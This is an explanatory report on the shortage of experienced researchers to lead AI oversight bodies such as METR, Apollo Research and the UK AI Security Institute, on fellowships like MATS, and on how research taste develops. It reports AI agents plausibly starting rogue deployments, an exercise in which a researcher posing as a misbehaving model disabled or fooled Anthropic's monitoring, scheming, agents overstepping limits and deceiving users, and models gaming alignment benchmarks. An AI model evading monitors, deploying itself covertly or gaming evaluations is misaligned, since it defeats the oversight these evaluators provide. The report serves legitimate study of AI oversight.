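# The shortage of experienced AI safety researchers to lead oversight organisations, and the programmes that train them

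## What oversight organisations are and who works in them

An oversight organisation is a body outside the AI companies' product teams that tests AI systems or checks the companies' claims about safety. Charities, businesses and government offices do this work. Their basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A simple example is DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with a US government centre and released in October 2026. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help someone make a useful substance or a harmful one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. The models answered about half the questions correctly, the best of them about two-thirds, and they usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially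 dangerous.

Other oversight work examines the risks from AI models used inside the companies that build them. In May 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, published its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given its staff access to their most capable internal models and to some unpublished information. METR concluded that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment" inside those companies, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the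 company's monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had been able to read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. Part of the job of leading such an organisation is choosing which experiments of this kind are worth weeks of a researcher's time.

### Five organisations and their staff

METR, based in Berkeley, California, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It is funded mainly by donations from donors including foundations, individuals and the TED-based Audacious Project. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses many free tokens from them (tokens are the units in which companies measure and sell the use of their models). METR lists 25 technical and seven operations staff by name, besides its leaders and policy staff. *Is METR A Meaningful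 Check On Anthropic?*, by the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026), cites a total of about 35, the figure METR gives to journalists. METR's undated job advert, *Operations Lead*, describes a team of about 25.

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specialises in scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. It began as a nonprofit legally housed within a larger charity. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that it made the change because a nonprofit would struggle to meet the demand for its work. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, and philanthropy still pays for part of its research and policy work. It now also makes software that monitors companies' coding agents. Of the 36 staff listed on its website, 27 are technical. *Apollo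 Update May 2026* (2026) reported three people in a new San Francisco office and plans for ten or more there by the end of the year. In November Apollo Research described a four-month pilot with OpenAI that covers training and internal use as well as finished models, and involves six evaluators, equal to a sixth of its listed staff.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is much bigger. It is part of the British government, which set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and funds it. UK AISI had a little over 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and by the summer of 2026 it reported over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

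Its American counterpart also began as an AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and since autumn 2026 has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that his successor resigned after a few months, that the head of NIST has been filling in, and that the centre had lost staff and stopped publishing its research. An outside estimate from September 2025 put its full-time staff at about ten. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding,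 according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The EU AI Office is a department of the European Commission, set up in 2024 and funded from the EU budget. It supervises the rules for general-purpose AI models in the EU's AI Act, so its role is set out in law, unlike METR's or Apollo's. By the same outside estimate, about 50 of its people worked on AI safety in September 2025. It also pays METR, under a small contract, for advice on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. The British institute is one of METR's donors.

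Most of these organisations are tiny compared with the companies they examine. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "such as METR" standing access to the company, much like an employee's. SE Gyges replied that METR could not be a meaningful check on a firm with thousands of employees. He added that Anthropic could withdraw the access at any time, that free tokens are worth a lot of money, and that METR itself acknowledges "strong social ties" between some of its staff and people at AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives also worry about such ties. Companies and safety officials answered that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading labs are well placed to judge what models can do.

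The complaint that there are too few qualified people is hard to dispute. The shortage also partly explains the complaint about independence, since a field with so few qualified people will keep drawing evaluators from the circles they evaluate. Contractors such as Booz Allen also test AI systems for clients and are further removed from those circles. But Booz Allen's head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and omit, for example, how often a model's code contains security holes.

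### How many people work on AI safety

In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations or in the safety teams of larger organisations. Around 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, governance or advocacy. A similar count in 2022 came to 400. The 2025 total comes from a list of 115 organisations, whose compiler estimated staff numbers mostly from their websites. These estimates may be too low or too high. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in California, was listed with ten technical staff but had about 18 by one member's estimate. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge was listed with 25 staff, though perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of advanced AI. The list also omits many Chinese groups, and academics who work on safety but don't describe their work that way.

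In April 2026, people who run training programmes in the field gave a looser, higher estimate of a few thousand researchers, plus a few hundred people in other roles. Growth alone probably does not explain the gap. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year, which would have taken 600 people to fewer than 700 by then. More likely, the larger figure includes people the 2025 count missed, such as academics and researchers between jobs. The 2025 count is still more useful for full-time posts at dedicated organisations, even if it is now somewhat low.

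Oversight organisations make up a modest share of either total. In the 2025 count, METR, Apollo and the technical side of the British institute had about 100 people between them, one in six of the technical workforce. Apollo and the British institute have each since reported about twice as many staff as the count gave them, though some of that difference may be due to undercounting.

### Where the training programmes came from

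Structured training for this work is about five years old. The best-known fellowship, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), began in 2021 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and ran its first cohorts that winter and during 2022. A fellowship is a funded programme of a few months in which participants do research under a mentor, an established researcher who supervises the content of the work. MATS ran its early cohorts partly by trial and error. For instance, it made seminars optional after fellows got less out of compulsory ones. Other programmes followed as AI models improved and AI safety became a more mainstream concern. By the spring of 2026, more than 20 research fellowships had started, and their organisers expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year, roughly twice the number of people counted in the whole field in 2025.

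### From first course to head of an organisation

Something like a standard career path developed with the programmes. A newcomer takes an introductory course, often from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, and then a technical bootcamp such as ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills needed for experiments on AI models. Many next do a part-time mentored project through SPAR, then apply for a full-time fellowship such as MATS, whose research phase lasted ten weeks in 2024. The jobs that follow are junior researcher, senior researcher, team lead and, for a few, head of an organisation.

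The early steps, including the fellowships, take weeks or months each. The later ones have no set length, but the limited evidence suggests they take years. MATS's staff think most people need years to build the skills to contribute meaningfully, so a ten-week programme has to choose people who already have most of those skills. A strong engineer or scientist from another field can still need six months or more of study before being useful. When METR advertised for researchers, it asked for two to ten years of research experience as well as research management skills, according to a summary of the advert on the job board Hirebase. That range covers both recent PhD graduates and people experienced enough to run a department.

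Many people do not move up through these roles in order. The British institute hired senior staff directly from AI companies and universities. METR's recent recruits include researchers from top PhD programmes, contractors who had already been building its software, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit. Founders often lead the organisations they started. Apollo opened in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers, and Marius Hobbhahn, one of its founders, still runs it. In government, the top job can depend on politics, as it did at the American centre, where directors served only briefly.

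The ladder also covers only researchers. Oversight organisations employ generalists too, who run programmes, operations or whole organisations. No comparable sequence of courses and fellowships leads to those jobs.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Two researchers at the same level of seniority can be good at quite different things. In 2024 MATS interviewed 31 people in the field, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, to find out whom employers wanted to hire. It identified three types of researcher, and its names for them have proved useful.

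A Connector links theory and experiment to create new research agendas, which are connected sets of questions that a team pursues over years. MATS's examples include Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (from which METR split off) and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in 2026. Connectors can usually design and run experiments themselves, but they use a worked-out theory of the problem to choose which ones to run. They tend to take a long time to become productive, because they first have to absorb a lot of other people's thinking and then test their own ideas in argument.

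An Iterator runs experiments quickly within an existing agenda. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic who has contributed to a wide range of experimental projects, is the central example. A good Iterator has a firm guess about how an experiment will turn out and knows what to run next as soon as a computer is free. Beginners of this type can be useful early on a team with many experiments waiting, and some develop their own sense of which questions are worth asking.

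An Amplifier knows enough to do research but is best at managing and communicating. MATS gives its own staff as the example. In a research organisation, an Amplifier is often deputy to someone with better research judgement and keeps people and projects on track. Employers can often hire Amplifiers from other fields because management experience carries over, but almost everyone who becomes a Connector on AI safety first spends years thinking about the subject.

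MATS treats all three as loose categories. Few people fit neatly into one, and the differences fade with experience. An Iterator who has run enough experiments can often do a Connector's job, and the most experienced researchers are frequently impossible to classify.

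## What the head of an oversight organisation has to do

In MATS's scheme, Connectors choose the questions and Amplifiers keep the team running. The head of an oversight organisation has to do some of both and also negotiate with companies many times the organisation's size, a skill the scheme doesn't include. Most of the job is deciding which risks to test for, what counts as sufficient evidence, what access to demand from a company, what to publish when the company withholds material, whom to hire, and how to stay independent of the people the organisation examines.

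### Choosing risks and weighing evidence

A team of thirty can investigate only a few things properly, so the choice matters a lot. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) argued for assessing whole companies at intervals instead of testing single models at release. A test at release comes too late for a model that the developer's own staff have been using for months, and it gives little information about the monitoring around that model. To judge what agents could do, METR set eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight. It also looked at public information about how AI performs in real use, and at evidence that was conspicuously missing. To judge what agents might try to do, it plotted incidents by how far an agent had knowingly overstepped the user's limits and how deceptive it had been. Deciding that all this was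 a better guide to risk than another benchmark score took research judgement.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, says she thinks the field is in too much of a hurry to audit. She points out that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark. She wants outside investigators to form hypotheses about risk, make them testable and look for creative ways to gather evidence. On this view, heading an oversight organisation is more like running a laboratory than running an accounting firm. Cotra still thinks auditing and verification are valuable, and more of the work may become routine if the industry ever agrees on technical standards. For now, a head with no feel for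 research is likely to have staff carefully checking claims that don't matter much.

Deciding whether the evidence is sufficient is also a research question. In early 2026 Anthropic argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker one, posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim, which left open whether the claim was true. METR then wrote an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, and in May METR (2026) said it expected the public version to follow them.

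A harder dispute concerned sensitivity, meaning the chance that a set of tests would catch a misaligned model. This was the main disagreement in METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer initially puts the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned at 10%, and the tests find nothing. If the tests would catch 90% of such models and never raise a false alarm, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would catch only 30%, it falls to about 7%. The true sensitivity is unknown, but researchers can get a rough estimate by deliberately training models to misbehave and counting how many the tests catch. A head who doesn't ask about sensitivity will accept a clean result without knowing how much it lowers the risk.

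### Bargaining over access and publication

METR has no legal power to demand anything from a company, so its head has to negotiate for access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its own report, including an unredacted one, and other material. A year later it gave METR much more access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR staff working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with Anthropic able to require redactions of some sensitive findings. The article also quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, cautioning that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

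A head has some bargaining power, because a company that wants the public to believe its safety claims needs a credible outsider to examine them. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has also signed an accord at the White House in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and talking to several more. The more evaluators a company can choose from, the less it loses if one leaves over bad terms. A head without political skill may accept whatever access the company offers, or insist on perfect access and get none.

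The head of an oversight organisation does best to settle the right to publish before the work starts, because afterwards the company knows what the evaluators have found. One example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers move faster. But METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

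Marking the gaps was probably METR's best choice. Refusing to publish would have left the public with only Anthropic's account, and publishing the conclusion without mentioning the gaps would have led readers to overestimate how much they could check. But marking the gaps still falls well short of what Cotra had asked for six weeks earlier. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that companies can copy each other's safety methods, scientists outside the industry can join the argument, and everyone can see which evaluators are good. With most of the best evidence missing, readers of the November assessment largely have to trust METR's judgement. Readers of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* were better off, because METR could state there that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its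 conclusions.

Publication takes research judgement as well as political skill. Somebody has to know which of the missing items would change a reader's mind.

### Hiring and staying independent

In a research organisation, hiring depends heavily on the ability to recognise good research, although it is usually classed as management. AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* describes the British institute's hiring process. Applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments such as a coding test, and then have two to four interviews, including a conversation with the leadership. A coding test can screen out weak engineers, but it can't show the head whether an applicant will notice that an experiment is measuring the wrong thing.

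Hiring is harder in government because some posts require security vetting. The common levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten, so the best researcher for a sensitive project may be ineligible to work on it. The head also has to choose senior staff carefully, because in a small organisation one poor senior hire can cause a whole line of research to fail.

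Independence is harder to manage, partly because it conflicts with expertise. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have both. They must understand how evaluations of the most advanced models can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to have adopted its developer's aims, and they must not own shares in the company. It is somewhat odd for a company to set the standard of independence for its own examiners, even when the standard is sensible.

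SE Gyges, whose doubts about METR's size and social ties came up earlier, would hold METR to the conflict-of-interest rules that accountants follow. Under those rules, accountants would normally have a conflict if they or their boss had lived with or dated the people being audited. He also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the research institute RAND, which got the money from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. He admits he can't prove that anyone meant the money for METR from the start. The head of an oversight organisation should know about indirect links like this before critics do, even though this one is no evidence that METR softened a finding.

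The field is so small that the accountants' rule on conflicts of interest would disqualify many of the people best able to do the work, so the practical answer for now is to be open about conflicts. SE Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result, which would be cheap and useful. Without a step like this, the public may dismiss even a correct finding as a favour to friends.

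### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It expected little harm from misalignment it already knew about, or from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations. It thought it very unlikely that a model had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had spotted. If misalignment did occur, Anthropic thought monitoring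 and other safeguards would probably limit the damage, though it was less confident of this for the hidden, pervasive kind. It also claimed that it had thought through the threats sufficiently and that there was little risk that someone had deliberately engineered misalignment.

Anthropic gave four reasons for considering hidden, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely": experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to be adversarial, the particular training the models had received, and the company's alignment assessment. It judged that each reason alone made such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them supports the stronger conclusion only if they can fail separately. If a model hid its aims well enough to get past all four, having four would add little.

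Three METR staff, including its founder Beth Barnes, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

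The difference in reasons matters more than the agreement, because good alignment training and strong safeguards might also protect people from the next model, but limited capability offers no protection once models become more capable. Anthropic itself acknowledged, as a limit of its analysis, that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. So METR was agreeing to a rating that could go out of date with the next release, using methods that might not detect the change.

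Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the company left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers couldn't check the examples, but METR told them in which direction the examples had shifted its view, which is far more useful than a general warning that some material is confidential.

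METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report, having taken on the work before Anthropic announced employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company and changed none of its conclusions. This is reassuring, though outsiders can't rule out that the veto influenced what the reviewers put in their first draft. METR expects different terms in future.

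A finding like "we agree, but for other reasons" can easily turn into "we agree" by the time it reaches the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, kept both halves in the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". Two weeks later, METR had a similar message about a different risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days after that, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, on the basis of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's review may or may not have influenced that decision. A reader who remembered only that the risk was low would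 have missed the possible threshold crossing, which was the more useful half of the finding.

### The research director's job at AISI

In August 2025 the British institute, AISI, advertised for a research director to do much of this work. Its research directors each head one technical team, not the whole institute. Candidates could choose safeguards, control, or cyber and autonomous systems, or propose a new team. The duties listed in AISI's *Research Director* (2025) include setting the team's vision, developing junior and mid-level researchers, helping to decide which questions the whole institute should study, and raising standards in methods, writing and hiring. The director also deals with AI companies, national security bodies and allied governments.

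AISI wanted someone who had led successful research teams, either in industry or as the head of an academic laboratory. It also wanted a clear view of which research would do most for AI safety, and the ability to build teams and get results based on that view. Candidates would typically need five or more years of research in modern machine learning. The role requires one person to have a Connector's judgement, an Amplifier's management skills and some diplomacy. Few people can have spent five years evaluating language models for dangerous abilities, because the work is so new, and the institute sensibly accepted experience in related areas, including research on making models more capable.

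Employers often hire people who lack something in the advert, so the list doesn't prove that every successful director needs all of it. But it matches the METR case quite closely, where somebody had to see the weakness in Anthropic's argument and get the review written and published on acceptable terms, though not necessarily the same person. The main difference is that AISI placed less weight on bargaining, perhaps because it is part of a government and has a director and other senior people to do it.

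### What the leaders did before

Researchers lead the two independent organisations. The government bodies mostly chose officials or policy specialists to lead them and put researchers beside or below those heads.

| Organisation | Leader | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Beth Barnes, founder and chief executive | Alignment research at OpenAI, and before that a job at DeepMind |
| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder and chief executive | Doctoral research in machine learning at Tübingen, research on AI trends at Epoch, and a MATS fellowship |
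| UK AISI | Adam Beaumont, director | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency |
| UK AISI | Jade Leung, chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser | Doctorate at Oxford on the governance of AI, then governance work at OpenAI |
| UK AISI | Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist | Led safety research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind |
| UK AISI | Yarin Gal, former research director | Professor of machine learning at Oxford |
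| CAISSI | Elizabeth Kelly, first director (no permanent director now) | Lawyer and White House adviser on economic policy |
| EU AI Office | Lucilla Sioli, first head | Economist and long-serving European Commission official |

The split probably reflects how people get these jobs as much as who does them best. Barnes and Hobbhahn founded their organisations to pursue research they already cared about. A government looks for someone who can handle ministers, budgets and security rules, and the civil service has many such people.

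The British institute is the clearest example of divided leadership. Beaumont, whom UK AISI named as its director in December 2025, came from the intelligence service. Leung, its chief technology officer since May 2024, made her career in AI governance and did not train as a machine-learning researcher. The research directors the institute advertised for in 2025 were to work with her and Irving on strategy. An official could run the organisation, a policy expert could connect it to the Prime Minister, and a scientist could look after the quality of the research. The institute's technical staff roughly tripled under this arrangement, which suggests that an oversight organisation can grow large without a researcher at its head, although growth is a poor measure of whether it studied the right questions.

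Dividing the work does not reduce the need for experienced researchers. The institute wanted a chief scientist and three research directors, one for each of three teams, whereas a small nonprofit might manage with one or two senior researchers. The division saves the researchers time, since someone else can deal with the Treasury, but it also makes the director dependent on scientists whose judgement he or she may be unable to check. By November 2026 the institute listed both Irving and Gal as former staff. A director who is not a researcher has to rely largely on other researchers' advice when replacing people like them.

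### Whether experts make better leaders

There are too few oversight organisations to compare, but researchers have studied expert leaders in other fields. Much of this research comes from Amanda Goodall, a management scholar in London. In *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (2009), she studied 55 British research universities. She compared how often each head's research had been cited, adjusted for differences between subjects, with the university's later results in government assessments of research quality. Universities with more highly cited heads tended to improve more. She also interviewed 26 heads of British and American universities, and suggested from their answers that scholars have more credibility with academic staff, understand the work better and set higher standards.

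Goodall looked at results after the appointment, which makes it less likely that success attracted distinguished leaders. But a university that has already decided to spend more on research may choose a distinguished scholar to carry out the plan, and it might have improved under a competent administrator too.

Her hospital study has a weaker design. In *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance* (2011), Goodall took the 100 highest-ranked American hospitals in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders and heart care) and checked whether the chief executive was a doctor. Quality scores were about 25% higher in hospitals run by doctors. The data cover only one year, so the explanation may be that the best hospitals find it easier to recruit doctors who can manage. The scores also depended partly on a hospital's reputation among doctors, and the sample left out ordinary hospitals.

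Benjamin Artz, Goodall and Andrew Oswald studied bosses further down the hierarchy in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-Being* (2017), using surveys of about 35,000 employees in the United States and Britain. They measured a supervisor's competence in several ways, such as asking workers whether the boss could do their job if necessary. Competence predicted job satisfaction more strongly than anything else they measured, including pay. In the data that followed the same people over time, workers who stayed in the same job became more satisfied when their supervisor's competence rose. This can't be explained by cheerful people giving everyone high marks, but workers who started to enjoy their job for another reason may also have started to think better of their boss. More satisfied researchers also don't necessarily produce better evaluations.

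These studies give moderate support to the idea that leaders should understand the work of the people they lead, but they do not show that the head of an oversight organisation must be a researcher. Goodall's results come closest to showing this, but vice-chancellors and hospital chief executives also have many senior experts to rely on, and the heads of METR and Apollo do not. Artz and colleagues studied immediate supervisors, who at AISI would be the research directors more than Beaumont. A large institute can probably do well under an official, as long as experienced researchers choose the questions and have the authority to say that the evidence is too weak. In an organisation of METR's size, the head will usually have to be one of those researchers, as Barnes was when she helped write the October review.

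## Research taste and how people acquire it

Research taste is the ability to pick promising research questions, scope them well and drop failing ones without constant guidance. MATS Research, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, called it perhaps the most essential skill for technical work on AI safety, and the most elusive. This independence matters in a field short of supervisors, because somebody who chooses well only with weekly correction still takes up a senior researcher's time.

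Taste is separate from technical skill. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies the inner workings of neural networks, divided research ability into taste and technique in the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. In machine learning, technique includes training models and programming well. Olah thinks people often learn technique best by programming alongside someone good at it, and that taste is probably harder to develop. An engineer with excellent technique but poor taste might spend six months building a flawless test for a danger that nobody disputes.

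Speed is also distinct from research taste. An Iterator will find out sooner that a question was poor, but may not know what to ask next.

Knowledge of the field is closer to taste, since nobody can judge a question without knowing what other people have tried, but plenty of well-read people still choose poor questions. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), which he describes as a rough note, Olah treats theoretical knowledge as a minimum requirement and warns beginners against trying to pick the perfect problem before they have done any hands-on work in the area. MATS made a similar division when it reviewed its summer 2023 programme, assessing the depth of fellows' technical skill, the breadth of their knowledge and their taste.

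Olah defines research taste narrowly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems, while Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, includes judgement throughout a project. His *How I think about my research process* distinguishes strategic decisions, such as the overall direction and when to give up, from tactical ones, such as which experiment to run next. He thinks beginners are rarely good at either. The head of an oversight organisation mainly needs strategic judgement, which takes longer to learn.

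### Deciding what to try first

Part of research taste is calculation. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (Steinhardt, 2018) treats a project as a series of uncertain steps and recommends starting with whichever reduces the uncertainty fastest.

Suppose an oversight organisation wants to measure how reliably monitoring software catches an AI agent that sabotages code. Step A is to train a model that sabotages code subtly enough to test the software, which takes one month and has a 30% chance of success. Step B is to build a realistic software project for the model to work on, which takes five months and has a 90% chance of success. (The numbers are invented.) Both steps have to succeed, and the team finds out whether a step has worked only when it is finished.

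If the team starts with A, it spends one month, and 30% of the time it spends another five, so the project takes an average of 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 months to succeed or fail. If it starts with B, the average is 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 months. The whole project has a 27% chance of success either way. A team with a supply of similar ideas would therefore succeed about every nine months if it always started with A, and about every 22 months if it always started with B.

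B is tempting because the team knows how to do it. Steinhardt, a computer scientist, used to start with the easy parts of his projects, and often had to throw that work away when the hard part turned out to be impossible. But starting with the easy part is sometimes better. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Doing the easy task first takes slightly less time on average, 246 minutes rather than 252.

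The general rule is to divide each step's chance of failure by the time it takes, and start with the step that scores highest. Step A scores 0.7 a month and step B 0.02. The rule works for any number of steps if they succeed or fail independently and failures show up only at the end of a step. For steps that can fail at any moment, Steinhardt gives a different formula. That formula narrowly reverses the order in his own example but puts A even further ahead in this one.

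Researchers can often do better still by finding a quick test of each step before doing any of them properly, which Steinhardt calls de-risking. A researcher who needs a large dataset, for instance, can download a few thousand entries and read some of them before spending weeks on the rest. Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before he adopted this method, and afterwards finished a project every four months on average. He changed other things at the same time, so the method may explain only part of the improvement.

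The arithmetic is easy, and researchers need taste mostly to estimate the numbers that go into it. A rough estimate is enough to order the steps, since the team should start with A unless it thinks A is more than 98% likely to work. Deciding whether to take on the project at all requires a much more accurate estimate. If the team gives A an 80% chance when the true chance is 30%, it will expect the project to succeed 72% of the time, nearly three times the true rate. An experienced researcher may have seen enough similar attempts to guess 30%. The calculation also assumes that the result is worth having, so an experienced researcher will ask what anybody would do differently once they knew the answer.

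Researchers also have to judge what to conclude when a step fails. Steinhardt points out that one failed experiment may cover only a thousandth of the possible ways to carry out an idea, so it is weak evidence against the idea unless the researcher works out why it failed. He once spent months on approaches that all failed for the same reason, although he had enough evidence to see this after a couple of weeks. Researchers can also stay on a problem too long. Olah observes that many start on one more or less by circumstance and then find it hard to leave. He suggests that they set aside a week or two every year or two to list the most promising directions and ask which they would choose if they were starting again.

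### Why taste grows slowly

It often takes months to find out whether a research idea was good, so Olah estimates that a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on taste each year. A 12-week fellowship provides about one, and that result may reflect a programming error or the mentor's help rather than the quality of the idea.

One result is weak evidence of research taste, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose half the projects chosen by someone with good taste succeed, and a quarter of those chosen by someone with mediocre taste. An observer who starts out undecided about a researcher should be only 67% confident that the researcher has good taste after seeing one success. Reaching 95% confidence would take roughly twenty projects, or nearly seven years at Steinhardt's pace. Employers similarly told MATS Research that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent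 researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

Some fellows get no practice in choosing a project. In the summer 2023 cohort at MATS, about a quarter of fellows had complete control over their research direction, and another quarter picked a project from a list or had one assigned to them. The rest were somewhere in between. On average, fellows rated the programme 6.9 out of 10 for improving their ability to adjust their research direction independently, and 5.9 for improving their ability to develop a theory of change, an account of how their research would reduce the risk. They rated it 7.2 for improving their technical skills, on a slightly different scale. People are not very good judges of their own improvement, but the research plans that fellows wrote halfway through the programme showed a similar weakness. Fellows tended to lose the most marks on their explanations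 of the threat and how their work would help, and did better on the plan of work. Some fellows put little effort into these plans, which makes the marks less informative.

A few mentors in that cohort told fellows to change projects often and worry less about results. This gives fellows more practice at choosing projects, but they finish fewer papers. That matters because, by the end of the programme, the fellows named their publication record as the main obstacle to a career in the field.

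Olah's exercises mostly give researchers more feedback, but of lower quality. In the exercise he thinks is probably the most useful, a researcher lists ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and then discusses the ratings that still seem wrong. This can produce twenty opinions in an afternoon, whereas a year of research might produce three results. He also suggests watching what happens when somebody else publishes an idea the researcher once had, which is uncomfortable but takes no extra work. The other exercises are asking researchers how they choose problems, reading the history of science, and considering how one's own research community's taste has been wrong in the last few years.

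Nanda recommends making predictions and checking them. He compares a mentor's advice to the labelled examples used to train a machine-learning system. A student who guesses the mentor's answer before asking, and then works out why the guess was wrong, can learn a lot from a weekly meeting. Tactical judgement improves fastest this way, because a researcher often knows within days whether an experiment was well designed. It may therefore be reasonable to trust a junior researcher with a series of experiments years before trusting them with a research agenda.

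The weakness of learning from a mentor's ratings is that they reflect the mentor's own taste. Christian Szegedy, another AI researcher, commented on Olah's exercises that most of his own errors had come from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work had begun with ideas everybody called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, because people who defied their mentors and failed are less likely to give advice about it. He also suspected that many doctoral students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start. Szegedy's worry seems serious for oversight organisations, because if a small, close-knit group of mentors has overlooked a risk, students who learn to predict their ratings will probably overlook it too.

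### Do mentors pass on their taste?

Many researchers believe they learned taste from someone who had it. In *Practicing AI research*, for example, Jason Wei credits working closely with a very successful researcher who had no interest in incremental ideas. Studies of scientific careers fit such accounts, though they measure success rather than taste.

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) used records of nearly 40,000 scientists who had published about 1.17 million papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. It compared students whose mentors went on to win scientific prizes with similar students of other mentors. Students of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win a prize themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field, and were also more likely to pioneer their own research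 topics. The most successful students did not follow their mentors' topics, and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with them. This is consistent with good mentors teaching students how to choose questions, not just which ones to work on.

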